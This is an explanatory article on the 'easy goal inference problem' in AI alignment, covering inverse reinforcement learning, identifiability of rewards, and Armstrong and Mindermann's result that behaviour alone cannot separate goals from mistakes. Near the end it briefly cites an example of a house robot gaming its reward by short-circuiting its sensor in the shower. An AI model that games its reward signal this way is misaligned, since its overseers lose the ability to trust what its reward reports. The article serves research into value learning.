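# The easy goal inference problem: whether complete knowledge of human behaviour and unlimited computation would reveal what people want

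## The problem and the terms it needs

The easy goal inference problem is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a machine knows what a person would do in every possible situation and has unlimited computing power. The problem is to work out from this, even roughly, what the person wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed it in a short essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, and judged it to be wide open. The problem is called "easy" because a real machine would have only limited data about behaviour and limited computing power.

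The essay first appeared on Christiano's blog about AI control, most likely in the spring of 2015. This estimate is based on the comments under Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), posted on the forum LessWrong on 14 April, in which another commenter quotes the definition back to Christiano and disputes how hard the problem is.

Christiano examined a plan in which an AI system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps while working alongside the user and asking questions. Researchers can start now by building systems that watch people, infer their goals and help. Such systems have commercial uses, and they let researchers check in each domain whether the ability to infer goals is keeping up with the ability to act. Christiano otherwise liked the plan but worried about its inference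 step, which assumes that a person is an imperfect rational agent, someone who has real values but pursues them badly, and that a good enough method could recover those values from the person's behaviour.

### What the problem grants and what it asks

To isolate that assumption, Christiano removed every other difficulty he could. "Given no algorithmic limitations and access to the complete human policy", he wrote, the task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

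"No algorithmic limitations" means that the machine can run any computation, however long it takes. It could write out every theory of the person that fits into a million pages and check each one against the data. Any difficulty that remains therefore doesn't come from a lack of computing power.

A policy is a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation. The complete human policy is a lookup table that lists what a person would do next after every sequence of observations they could make. Because the table covers whole sequences rather than single observations, it captures the effects of memory and learning. It also includes sequences that no one has experienced. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later built a series of essays around the problem, described an equivalent in *What is ambitious value learning?* as the ability to put a person in any simulated world, however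 complicated, give them false memories of the life that led up to it, and watch how they act.

Because speech is behaviour, the table includes the person's answer to every question anyone could ask them, in every wording, on good days and bad, before and after a year of thinking it over. Interviewing the person would therefore add no information.

Christiano asks for little in return. "Any reasonable representation" could be a numerical score, a ranking of outcomes or a computer program. "Any reasonable approximation" allows some error, so an answer could misjudge how much somebody likes jazz, but it could not mistake their fears for their hopes. "That human" is a single person, so nobody has to reconcile the wishes of people who disagree. The machine also does not have to act on what it finds.

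Shah lists several practical problems that these assumptions remove. The machine cannot go wrong by acting on a half-learned description of someone's values, applying that description in circumstances where it no longer holds, or getting stuck on a poor description when a better one exists. The remaining problem, which he calls the specification problem, is to define the behaviour one would want from an AI system, as distinct from computing it. A solution can be hopelessly impractical, provided that it would give the right answer in theory.

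Assuming unlimited data and computation helps identify obstacles that more of the same data or a faster computer could not remove. Christiano expected "business as usual" progress in AI to yield machines that predict people fairly well and match expert performance. He wanted to isolate what else one would need to know, and he was unsure that such progress would make it any easier to find.

Even if the easy problem can be solved, the solution might be worthless in practice, because nobody will ever have the table. The argument also applies only to the kind of evidence the table contains. Failure with the table does not rule out success using facts about how a brain arrives at its actions, or assumptions a researcher might bring from outside.

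### The table and the record of history

It is worth setting the table beside the largest body of behavioural data that anyone could hope to collect, the record of human history. A person lives through one sequence of observations, and so visits a single path of rows in their own table. Suppose, absurdly, that someone makes 20 observations in a lifetime and that each has only two possible values. Their table has

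$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}150$$

rows, and their life fills in 20 of them. Diaries, cameras and neighbours catch some of the 20. With realistic numbers the visited share is smaller beyond any comparison. All that people have ever done, said and written is a sample of this sort, drawn from the tables of everyone who has lived, with most of the sample lost.

If two theories of what a person wants fit every row of the table equally well, they also fit any selection of rows equally well, including the rows that happened to be recorded. The historical record therefore cannot show which theory is right.

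This holds for history only when history is read as behaviour. A historian who finds a letter full of regret and concludes that the writer acted against their own wishes is relying on a view about how such letters relate to wishes. The table contains the words of the letter but not that view. A machine that had processed every book and recording in existence could get further than the table allows only by adding a similar assumption, which would need its own defence.

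### Why copying the person is not enough

The table makes prediction trivial, because the machine only has to find the right row and read off the action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set up a formal version of the problem in which the machine has the person's exact policy. They point out that further observation then adds no information, since the machine can already predict every action.

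For some purposes, it is enough for the machine to do whatever the person would have done. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the family of methods that infer a reward function, or numerical score of what someone wants, from observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes imitation as one use of IRL. Christiano agrees that IRL is clearly powerful when the goal is to perform a task as well as an expert.

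But a machine that copies a person also copies their mistakes. A chess player's table includes their blunders, and a machine that follows the table will make the same ones. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads to "human mimicry and no farther". The usual way to improve a model in machine learning is to make it more accurate, but this model is already perfectly accurate, so measuring accuracy can't show which actions to change. To achieve the person's goals better than the person does, the machine has to distinguish the actions that served those goals from the ones that failed them, and the table doesn't record which are which.

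Doing better than humans is also much of what people hope to get from AI. Christiano thinks existing methods suffice for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He is concerned with decisions like how to design a city or run a company, where people would want AI to do more than reproduce what human planners and managers already do. Armstrong and Mindermann add two reasons for wanting to know the goal as well as the behaviour. A machine can pursue a goal in an environment where it has no behaviour to copy, and people can more easily interpret what a machine is doing if they know its goal.

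Shah calls the larger project ambitious value learning, which he defines as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. A utility function, like a reward function, is a numerical score of what someone wants. The project is ambitious because success requires a function that captures what humans care about well enough that a more capable optimiser could make the world better for them than they could themselves.

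By early November 2018 Shah had republished Christiano's essay on the AI Alignment Forum, as the second post in the first part of his sequence *Value Learning*. The change of vocabulary puzzled at least one reader, who asked whether "goal inference" and "ambitious value learning" were the same thing. The reply was that the easy goal inference problem is ambitious value learning, assuming infinite computation and infinite data about human behaviour. The outputs differ slightly, because Christiano would accept any reasonable representation and Shah's definition calls for a utility function, but Shah thought readers could safely picture a utility function in both. He told commenters that he meant to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for, and he included Christiano's essay near the start of that argument.

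### The runner on the sofa

Suppose someone decides on Sunday evening to go running after work on Monday, and puts their shoes by the door. On Monday they come home and stay on the sofa. Their policy includes both behaviours, with one row for Sunday and one for Monday.

What they want is a separate matter, and a reward function represents it as a numerical score for situations and actions. If the effort of a run scores −6 for this person on the day, and the health and satisfaction it brings later score +10, the run is worth 4 points overall, so the evening on the sofa was a mistake.

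Explaining how someone with that reward function could end up on the sofa requires a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose the person's planner counts everything in the future at half its value. On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit of the run lie in the future, so the run seems worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) - \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 2$ points and the person gets out their shoes. On Monday, the effort is immediate and counts in full while the benefit still counts by half, so the run seems worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) - 6 = -1$ point and the person sits down instead.

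A quite different pair produces the same behaviour on Sunday and Monday. Perhaps this person gets 1 point of pleasure from making healthy plans and loses 4 points by running, with no significant later benefit. Their planner is flawless, since they enjoy making the plan and would only lose by carrying it out. A machine built to help should get an impatient would-be runner out of the door, but someone who merely enjoys planning would rather be left alone.

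Other rows of the table would count against some of these stories, for instance the row in which the person has bet money on going. They cannot settle the matter by themselves, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, some planner connects any reward function whatever to any policy whatever. Their notation makes the structure plain. Let $S$ be the set of situations and $A$ the set of actions. Then:

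- a policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$;
- a reward function is a function $R: S \times A \to [-1, 1]$, where the limits only fix the scale;
- a planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy.

A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, and every compatible pair is a candidate account of the person. A situation can include the whole history of observations, so $\pi$ can represent Christiano's table. The machine is given $\pi$ and has to infer $R$, but $p$ is also unknown.

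An error model is an assumption, made by whoever is inferring a person's goals, about how that person's planner departs from the best pursuit of those goals. The assumption may be wrong. "Counts the future at half its value" is an error model, and so is "never makes a mistake". Even taking people at their word involves one. When a commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested that the machine should first learn how people want their lives to go, Shah replied that the proposal already contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go.

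Christiano called the error model "the main affair". The difference between helping a person and copying them depends on it, because it determines which parts of their behaviour the machine should throw out. He did not expect anyone to write down a good one soon. He thought that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than producing a complete model of human behaviour, and that cognitive science might sooner show the question to be ill defined than answer it. Nine years later, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave much the same assessment of the size of the task, saying that a complete account of how human preferences relate to human behaviour would amount to solving many of the main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and decision science.

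## Inferring a goal from a person whose rationality is known

In the story of the runner on the sofa, both the reward function and the planner were unknown. Most work on IRL assumes the planner and looks only for the reward function. The researcher writes down an error model as a formula, then asks which reward functions, combined with that planner, would produce the observed behaviour. Research in machine learning and economics has produced fairly exact answers to this question.

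### States, actions and values

The method needs a description of the person's surroundings. The standard one is a Markov decision process without a reward function, which Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay that Shah included in *Value Learning*, build from three parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that the person and their surroundings can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$.

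If the task is to control a car, the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function describes how the car responds to them. There is usually also a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. Unlike the runner on the sofa, someone who discounts by the same factor at every step doesn't change their mind merely because time has passed.

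Once a reward function $R$ is added, every action has a value. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the person can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and choose as well as possible from then on:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_R(s',a').$$

A perfectly rational person always takes an action with the highest value. Real people slip, so a usable error model has to give worse actions some probability as well. The most common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

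$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1.

### Bayesian IRL

According to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir were the first to combine this formula with Bayesian inference, in 2007. Their method has three steps.

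1. Choose a prior $P(R)$, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any behaviour comes in.
2. For each candidate, work out the likelihood, meaning the probability that a noisily rational person with that reward function would have done what this person did.
3. Multiply the two and rescale so that the results add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in the light of the behaviour.

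For observed pairs of states and actions $(s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_n,a_n)$, which together make up the data $D$, the calculation is

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

In practice there are too many reward functions to score one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir drew random samples from the posterior. A machine with the unlimited computing power that Christiano assumes could score every candidate.

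The prior can matter even in methods that don't explicitly use one. One early IRL algorithm looks for the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that this algorithm gives the same answer as Bayesian IRL with a prior favouring reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. Anyone who used the algorithm was therefore implicitly assuming that people care about few things.

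### A commuter with two routes

Suppose a commuter chooses between route A and route B every morning, and that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's. The difference in value between the routes is then just the difference in reward. Call it $\Delta$, positive if the commuter prefers A. The formula reduces to

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and three candidates have equal prior probability: the commuter prefers A by 1 point, is indifferent, or prefers B by 1 point. In the first ten days, the commuter takes A seven times. Someone who prefers A by 1 point takes it with probability 0.731, so the likelihood of this record is $0.731^7 \times 0.269^3 \approx 0.0022$. The likelihood is about 0.0010 for someone who is indifferent and 0.00004 for someone who prefers B by 1 point. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 68%, 31% and 1%.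 If the commuter has taken A on 73 of the first 100 days, the probability that they prefer A by 1 point is above 99.99%.

The calculation also works without a list of candidates. A share of 73% means that $\beta\Delta = \ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, so if $\beta$ is 1, $\Delta$ is about 1.

All of this relied on knowing $\beta$. If it is unknown, other pairs fit the record just as well:

| $\beta$ | $\Delta$ (value of A minus value of B) | Chance of taking A |
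|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The three pairs give the same probability for every morning, so any given record, however long, is equally likely under all three. The posterior odds between them therefore always equal the prior odds.

The commuter with $\beta = 2$ is more reliable and cares less about the route than the commuter with $\beta = 1$. Observing more kinds of choice would not distinguish them, because halving every reward and doubling $\beta$ leaves the probability of every action in every state unchanged. The difference hardly matters if a machine only has to recommend a route, because it would recommend A to both. The commuter with $\beta = -1$ prefers B but usually takes A, so the machine should recommend B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines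 noisy rationality only for positive $\beta$, which excludes this third commuter by assumption. Without some such assumption, behaviour does not determine which route a commuter prefers or how strongly they prefer it.

When $\beta$ is known, the slips help show how strong a preference is. A commuter who never slipped would take A every day whether they preferred it by 1 point or by 100, whereas one who takes B on 27% of days can't prefer A very strongly. Skalse and colleagues similarly prove that when people compare pairs of outcomes, comparisons with this kind of noise pin down the reward function more tightly than flawless ones, because the error rate shows how close the two options were. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

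### Slips or unseen reasons

Since the 1980s, economists have had a parallel literature, known as dynamic discrete choice, on inferring people's preferences from their choices over time. They often use these methods to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a much lower tax on new cars. Rawat and Rust show that researchers in the two fields independently developed nearly the same mathematics, including the exponential formula for choice probabilities.

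In Bayesian IRL, the randomness represents errors, but in the economists' models the person makes no errors. Instead, each option carries an extra reward that varies from day to day and that the person can see but the researcher can't. So on 27% of mornings route B really is better, perhaps because the commuter has a parcel to collect on the way.

What would help the commuter depends on whether the mornings on B are slips or have unseen reasons behind them. Take $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, and count route B as worth 0 on average. If those mornings are slips, the commuter gets 0.73 points a day and would get 1 point by always taking A, so a machine that kept them on A would leave them 0.27 points a day better off. If the mornings have unseen reasons behind them, then under the distribution that economists usually assume, the commuter already gets $\ln(1+e) \approx 1.31$ points a day, and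 the same machine would leave them 0.31 points a day worse off. Both cases have the same record of behaviour, the same formula and the same average preference for A.

Some IRL methods use another interpretation, in which people get a bonus for varying their behaviour. This also leads to an exponential formula, but the value of an action includes future bonuses. Rawat and Rust remark that, from an economist's standpoint, it isn't clear why anyone should care about variety for its own sake. However, the bonus makes the mathematics easier, and several of the proofs below use it.

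### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Even if the person is perfectly rational and everybody knows it, their behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions.

One of these is zero everywhere. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in the paper of 2000 that made IRL a field, worked out exactly which reward functions fit an optimal policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the list of rewards $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

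$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, there is no state in which the person would gain by departing from the policy for one step. If $R$ is zero the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy at all. A person to whom nothing matters might as well do what this person does as anything else, and watching them for longer, or somewhere else, can't rule that out.

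Amin and Singh set this case aside, since researchers normally study people they believe want something. Noisy rationality with a known positive $\beta$ also resolves it, because a commuter who didn't care would take each route half the time.

A rational person would act the same in any environment if every reward were multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number were added to each, so their behaviour also fits the changed rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. This ambiguity is harmless for Christiano's problem, which concerns only one person's wants.

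Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding these terms never changes which policies are optimal. The terms cancel over a sequence of steps, because each step adds an amount for the state it reaches and the next step subtracts that amount. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and the person's actions don't affect it.

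Suppose someone can stay in and drink instant coffee, worth 1 point, or walk to a café. The walk itself is worth nothing, the café is worth 10 points one step later, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Walking has a value of $0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so they walk. Now let $\Phi$ be 4 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The walk is then worth 2 points in itself and the café 6, so walking still has a value of $2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$. The first set of rewards describes a person who puts up with a walk for good coffee, and the second describes a person who enjoys walking and likes the coffee somewhat less. The two would behave identically, and would choose the worse option equally often.

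Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure this freedom. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Identifying the reward function exactly is often unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity does no harm in an application if all the reward functions that remain possible lead to the same outcome. A machine that plans the coffee drinker's mornings in the usual surroundings can use either description.

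If the surroundings change, it may matter which goal the machine has inferred. Suppose a flood turns the walk into a loop that leads back home, with no coffee and nothing more to gain that morning. The person who walks for the coffee would stay in, since staying in is worth 1 point and the walk is now worth 0. A machine that had learned "walking is worth 2 points" would send them out into the rain.

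The advice was wrong because the machine attached the 2 points to the action of walking. If it had attached them to arriving at the café, as the shaping formula does, the flood would have removed them along with the café, and the advice would have been right. Shaping in that form is harmless in every environment with the same discount factor.

A reward function that assigns rewards to outcomes can fit a person's behaviour in one environment and still give the wrong average rewards in another. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a passenger values a punctual bus at 4 points and a late one at 0, so taking it is worth 2 points on average. Values of 100 and −96 have the same average and explain the same behaviour. If a new timetable makes the bus punctual 90% of the time, the average becomes 3.6 points under the true values and 80.4 under the false ones. Skalse and colleagues prove more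 generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give the actions in the new one any average rewards.

### Why patience is hard to infer

So far the discount factor has been known. If it isn't, the coffee drinker's behaviour has more possible explanations. They may discount the next step by half and value the café at 10 points, or discount it by a tenth and value the café at about 5.6. Either way, the walk is worth 5 points to them.

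Cao and colleagues prove, for the model with a bonus for variety, that this is no accident of the example. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the observed probability of each action. For any discount factor $\gamma$, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The simplest case sets $v$ to zero, so that the reward for an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by $\beta$. For the commuter with $\beta = 1$ that means −0.31 for route A and −1.31 for route B. Rawat and Rust use this reward function as a warning, because it fits any behaviour perfectly while saying only that people like doing what they do. It also shows why the discount factor generally can't be identified from behaviour in a single environment.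 Under this reward function every future state is worth zero, so it makes no difference how heavily the person discounts the future, and the fit is equally good at every $\gamma$.

Economists face an even harder version of the problem, since they may not know what the person believes about the consequences of each action. With ten states and two actions, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers across the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs, while behaviour supplies 10. Economists usually add assumptions until the two counts match.

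Researchers often assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs about what follows from their actions are correct. The researchers can then measure how often each outcome occurs and use those frequencies as the beliefs. They also often assume that they already know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This fixes one number per state, which removes the freedom that Cao and colleagues found. If the discount factor is also known, the remaining rewards follow from the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about the known reward "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the other rewards are also wrong, and predictions about a new policy may be wrong too.

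Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that restrictions on rewards can also make the discount factor identifiable for people with correct beliefs. For example, if the researcher knew that the café was worth 10 points and the walk was worth 5, the discount factor would have to be 0.5. Researchers can also use known goals to infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving in, so Anderson and colleagues assumed this and inferred what servers believe about their chances with different serves.

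### Watching the same person in several environments

The flood would have told an observer which coffee drinker they were dealing with. If the person stayed in they had been walking for the coffee, and if they went out anyway they enjoyed the walk. (They have to know about the flood. Steinhardt and Evans point out that someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed will seem, to a method that assumes full knowledge, to have wanted a walk.)

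Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify a person's reward function up to an added constant, provided that the same rewards drive behaviour in both and the environments differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains exactly what counts as sufficient in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward function one way for the first environment and another way for the second can produce the same false reward function. This is usually impossible when the actions are varied enough. Two environments that differ only slightly may meet the condition but still be of little use in practice, because small errors in the measured behaviour then become large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability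 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and also considers two people who share an environment and a reward function but differ in patience.

Amin and Singh go further and let the experimenter design the environments. To compare two states, the experimenter builds a world in which the person starts in one and can either stay there for good or cross to the other. A rational person who stays likes the first state at least as much as the second, whatever their discount factor. One world can hold many such pairs, so each new world halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In each of the other states, the experimenter then offers the person a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that gives the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and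 the best state otherwise. If they are indifferent when $\alpha$ is 0.3, the state scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the whole procedure needs about 21 worlds.

Nobody can rearrange a real person's world so freely, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a simulated maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the error on the worst-estimated square still averaged more than 5 points. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked well for identifying the rewards.

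Christiano's table would remove the practical obstacle, because it already covers a long life in a simulated world built to Amin and Singh's design. If the person were known to be rational and wanted the same things in every such world, the machine could look up the answers to all the tests and work out the reward function, except for its units. It could work out the discount factor from other rows, in which the person chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

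The easy goal inference problem is nearly solved for a rational person, but the solution depends entirely on the assumed planner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely either perfectly rational or noisily rational in the way the formula describes. Someone who reliably chose the worse of any two options would stay in the state they liked less and turn down every gamble worth taking. Amin and Singh's procedure would still produce an answer, but it would be the reverse of the person's preferences.

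## Why complete behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

Amin and Singh's procedure goes wrong when it assumes the wrong planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumptions about the planner, even a complete table of behaviour leaves every reward function possible. They also argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, can't replace the missing assumptions. The proof about behaviour is two lines long and leaves little to dispute, but the argument about simplicity combines theorems with a conjecture that is much easier to doubt.

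### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 concerns pairs $(p, R)$ that are compatible with a policy $\pi$, meaning that $p(R) = \pi$. It has two parts:

- for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$;
- for every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Any reward function $R$ can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, namely the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. By definition, a planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function.

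A machine that knows a person's whole policy can't rule out any reward function, though it can rule out some planners, such as one that always returns a policy other than the person's. Ordinary reward ambiguity, such as the kind potential shaping causes, shrinks when an observer watches a rational person in more environments. The ambiguity between goals and mistakes need not shrink, because a planner that ignores rewards can match the person's behaviour in every environment.

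Armstrong had already made the point in an October 2017 essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. It describes an agent whose entire program is to press button 0 until someone outside presses button X, then press button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Each of three readings fits this program exactly. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure.

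One commenter objected that this agent is less like a person than a thermostat is, so proofs about it hardly matter. Armstrong replied that the agent was an example, not a proof, and that the same problem arises with chess programs. If a program tends to keep its bishops, that might be its goal, or it might be designed to win but have a bad estimate of what a bishop is worth.

### A person with two situations

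Suppose an office worker only ever faces two situations. A packet of biscuits is either open on the desk or shut in a cupboard, and in each case the worker can eat one or leave them. Their complete policy is:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Biscuits on the desk | Eats one |
| Biscuits in the cupboard | Leaves them |

Most people would probably say that this worker would rather not eat biscuits but gives in when they are within reach. This sensible explanation pairs a reward function $R^*$ with a planner $p^*$. The reward function gives 1 point for leaving the biscuits and 0 for eating one, in both situations. The planner takes the action with the higher reward when the biscuits are in the cupboard, but eats one when they are on the desk, whatever the rewards.

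Armstrong and Mindermann build three other explanations out of nothing but the policy. They call these pairs degenerate.

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Its partner is the reward function that is 0 everywhere, so this worker wants nothing and follows the table anyway.
- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner $R_\pi$ gives 1 point for whatever the worker actually does and 0 for anything else, so this worker wants to do exactly what they do.
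- The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is $-R_\pi$, so this worker wants to do the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

The minus signs follow a general rule. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p, -R)$ always produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, because the two signs cancel. The sensible explanation therefore also has a negated version, in which the worker wants to eat biscuits, does so at the desk, and makes a mistake at the cupboard.

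| Explanation | Desk: reward for eating / leaving | Cupboard: reward for eating / leaving | How the planner chooses | Predicted behaviour | Best policy for these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Higher reward at the cupboard, always eats at the desk | Eats at desk, leaves in cupboard | Never eat |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows the table | Eats at desk, leaves in cupboard | Any |
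| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Higher reward | Eats at desk, leaves in cupboard | Eat only at the desk |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lower reward | Eats at desk, leaves in cupboard | Eat only from the cupboard |
| Negated sensible | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Lower reward at the cupboard, always eats at the desk | Eats at desk, leaves in cupboard | Always eat |

The anti-greedy planner at the desk, for instance, compares −1 for eating with 0 for leaving, and eats because −1 is lower. All five pairs predict the same table. But two actions in each of two situations allow only four policies, and each is the best policy under exactly one of the explanations with non-zero rewards. Even if a machine designed to help this worker knew everything the worker will ever do, the table would give it no grounds for preferring any of the four.

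Counting the possibilities shows how little the machine can learn from the table. Suppose each of the four rewards can only be 0 or 1, which makes 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{16}$ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any given reward function, a quarter of the planners produce the worker's table. If the machine starts by treating every planner as equally likely, whatever the reward function, the table rules out three quarters of the pairs of reward function and planner but leaves each reward function as probable as before.

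The general formula for the probability of a policy, given a reward function, averages over the planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The sum cannot be calculated until someone supplies $P(p)$, a view about which planners people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Here the "is" is the person's behaviour, and the "ought" is the reward function that a machine should serve.

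### What the ignorance could cost

A machine that can't identify the reward function might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. There is a limit to how well caution can work. Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$ under reward function $R$, and let $V_R^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect. The regret is the difference:

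$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^\pi(s).$$

For every policy $\pi$ that the machine could follow,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

There is always some reward function under which the machine's policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. If the sensor could be wrong anywhere and in any way, the robot can't determine whether the reading in the shower or the one for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise treat a person's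 behaviour as a corrupted version of the best policy for that person's goals.

The proof pairs each reward function $R$, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $R^- = 1 - R$. Over $t$ steps, a policy that collects $G$ points under $R$ collects $t - G$ under $R^-$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the best and worst totals that any policy can get under $R$. The machine's regret is then $M - G$ under $R$. Under $R^-$ the best total is $t - m$, so the regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M - m)/2$. Choosing the $R$ for which $M - m$ is largest gives the bound.

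Suppose a machine decides on each of ten days whether the office worker eats a biscuit. The worker gets 1 point either for each day without a biscuit or for each day with one, and we can't tell which from the table. Serving biscuits on three days loses 3 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Serving them on five days limits the loss to 5, and no plan can guarantee a smaller loss. Serving them every day, or never, could lose all 10.

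*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) obtains the same factor of one half for the share of attainable value a policy loses, if the set of possible reward functions is varied enough. Its simplest example has two states, only one of which has value under the true reward function. Without knowing which state that is, the machine can do no better than alternate between them.

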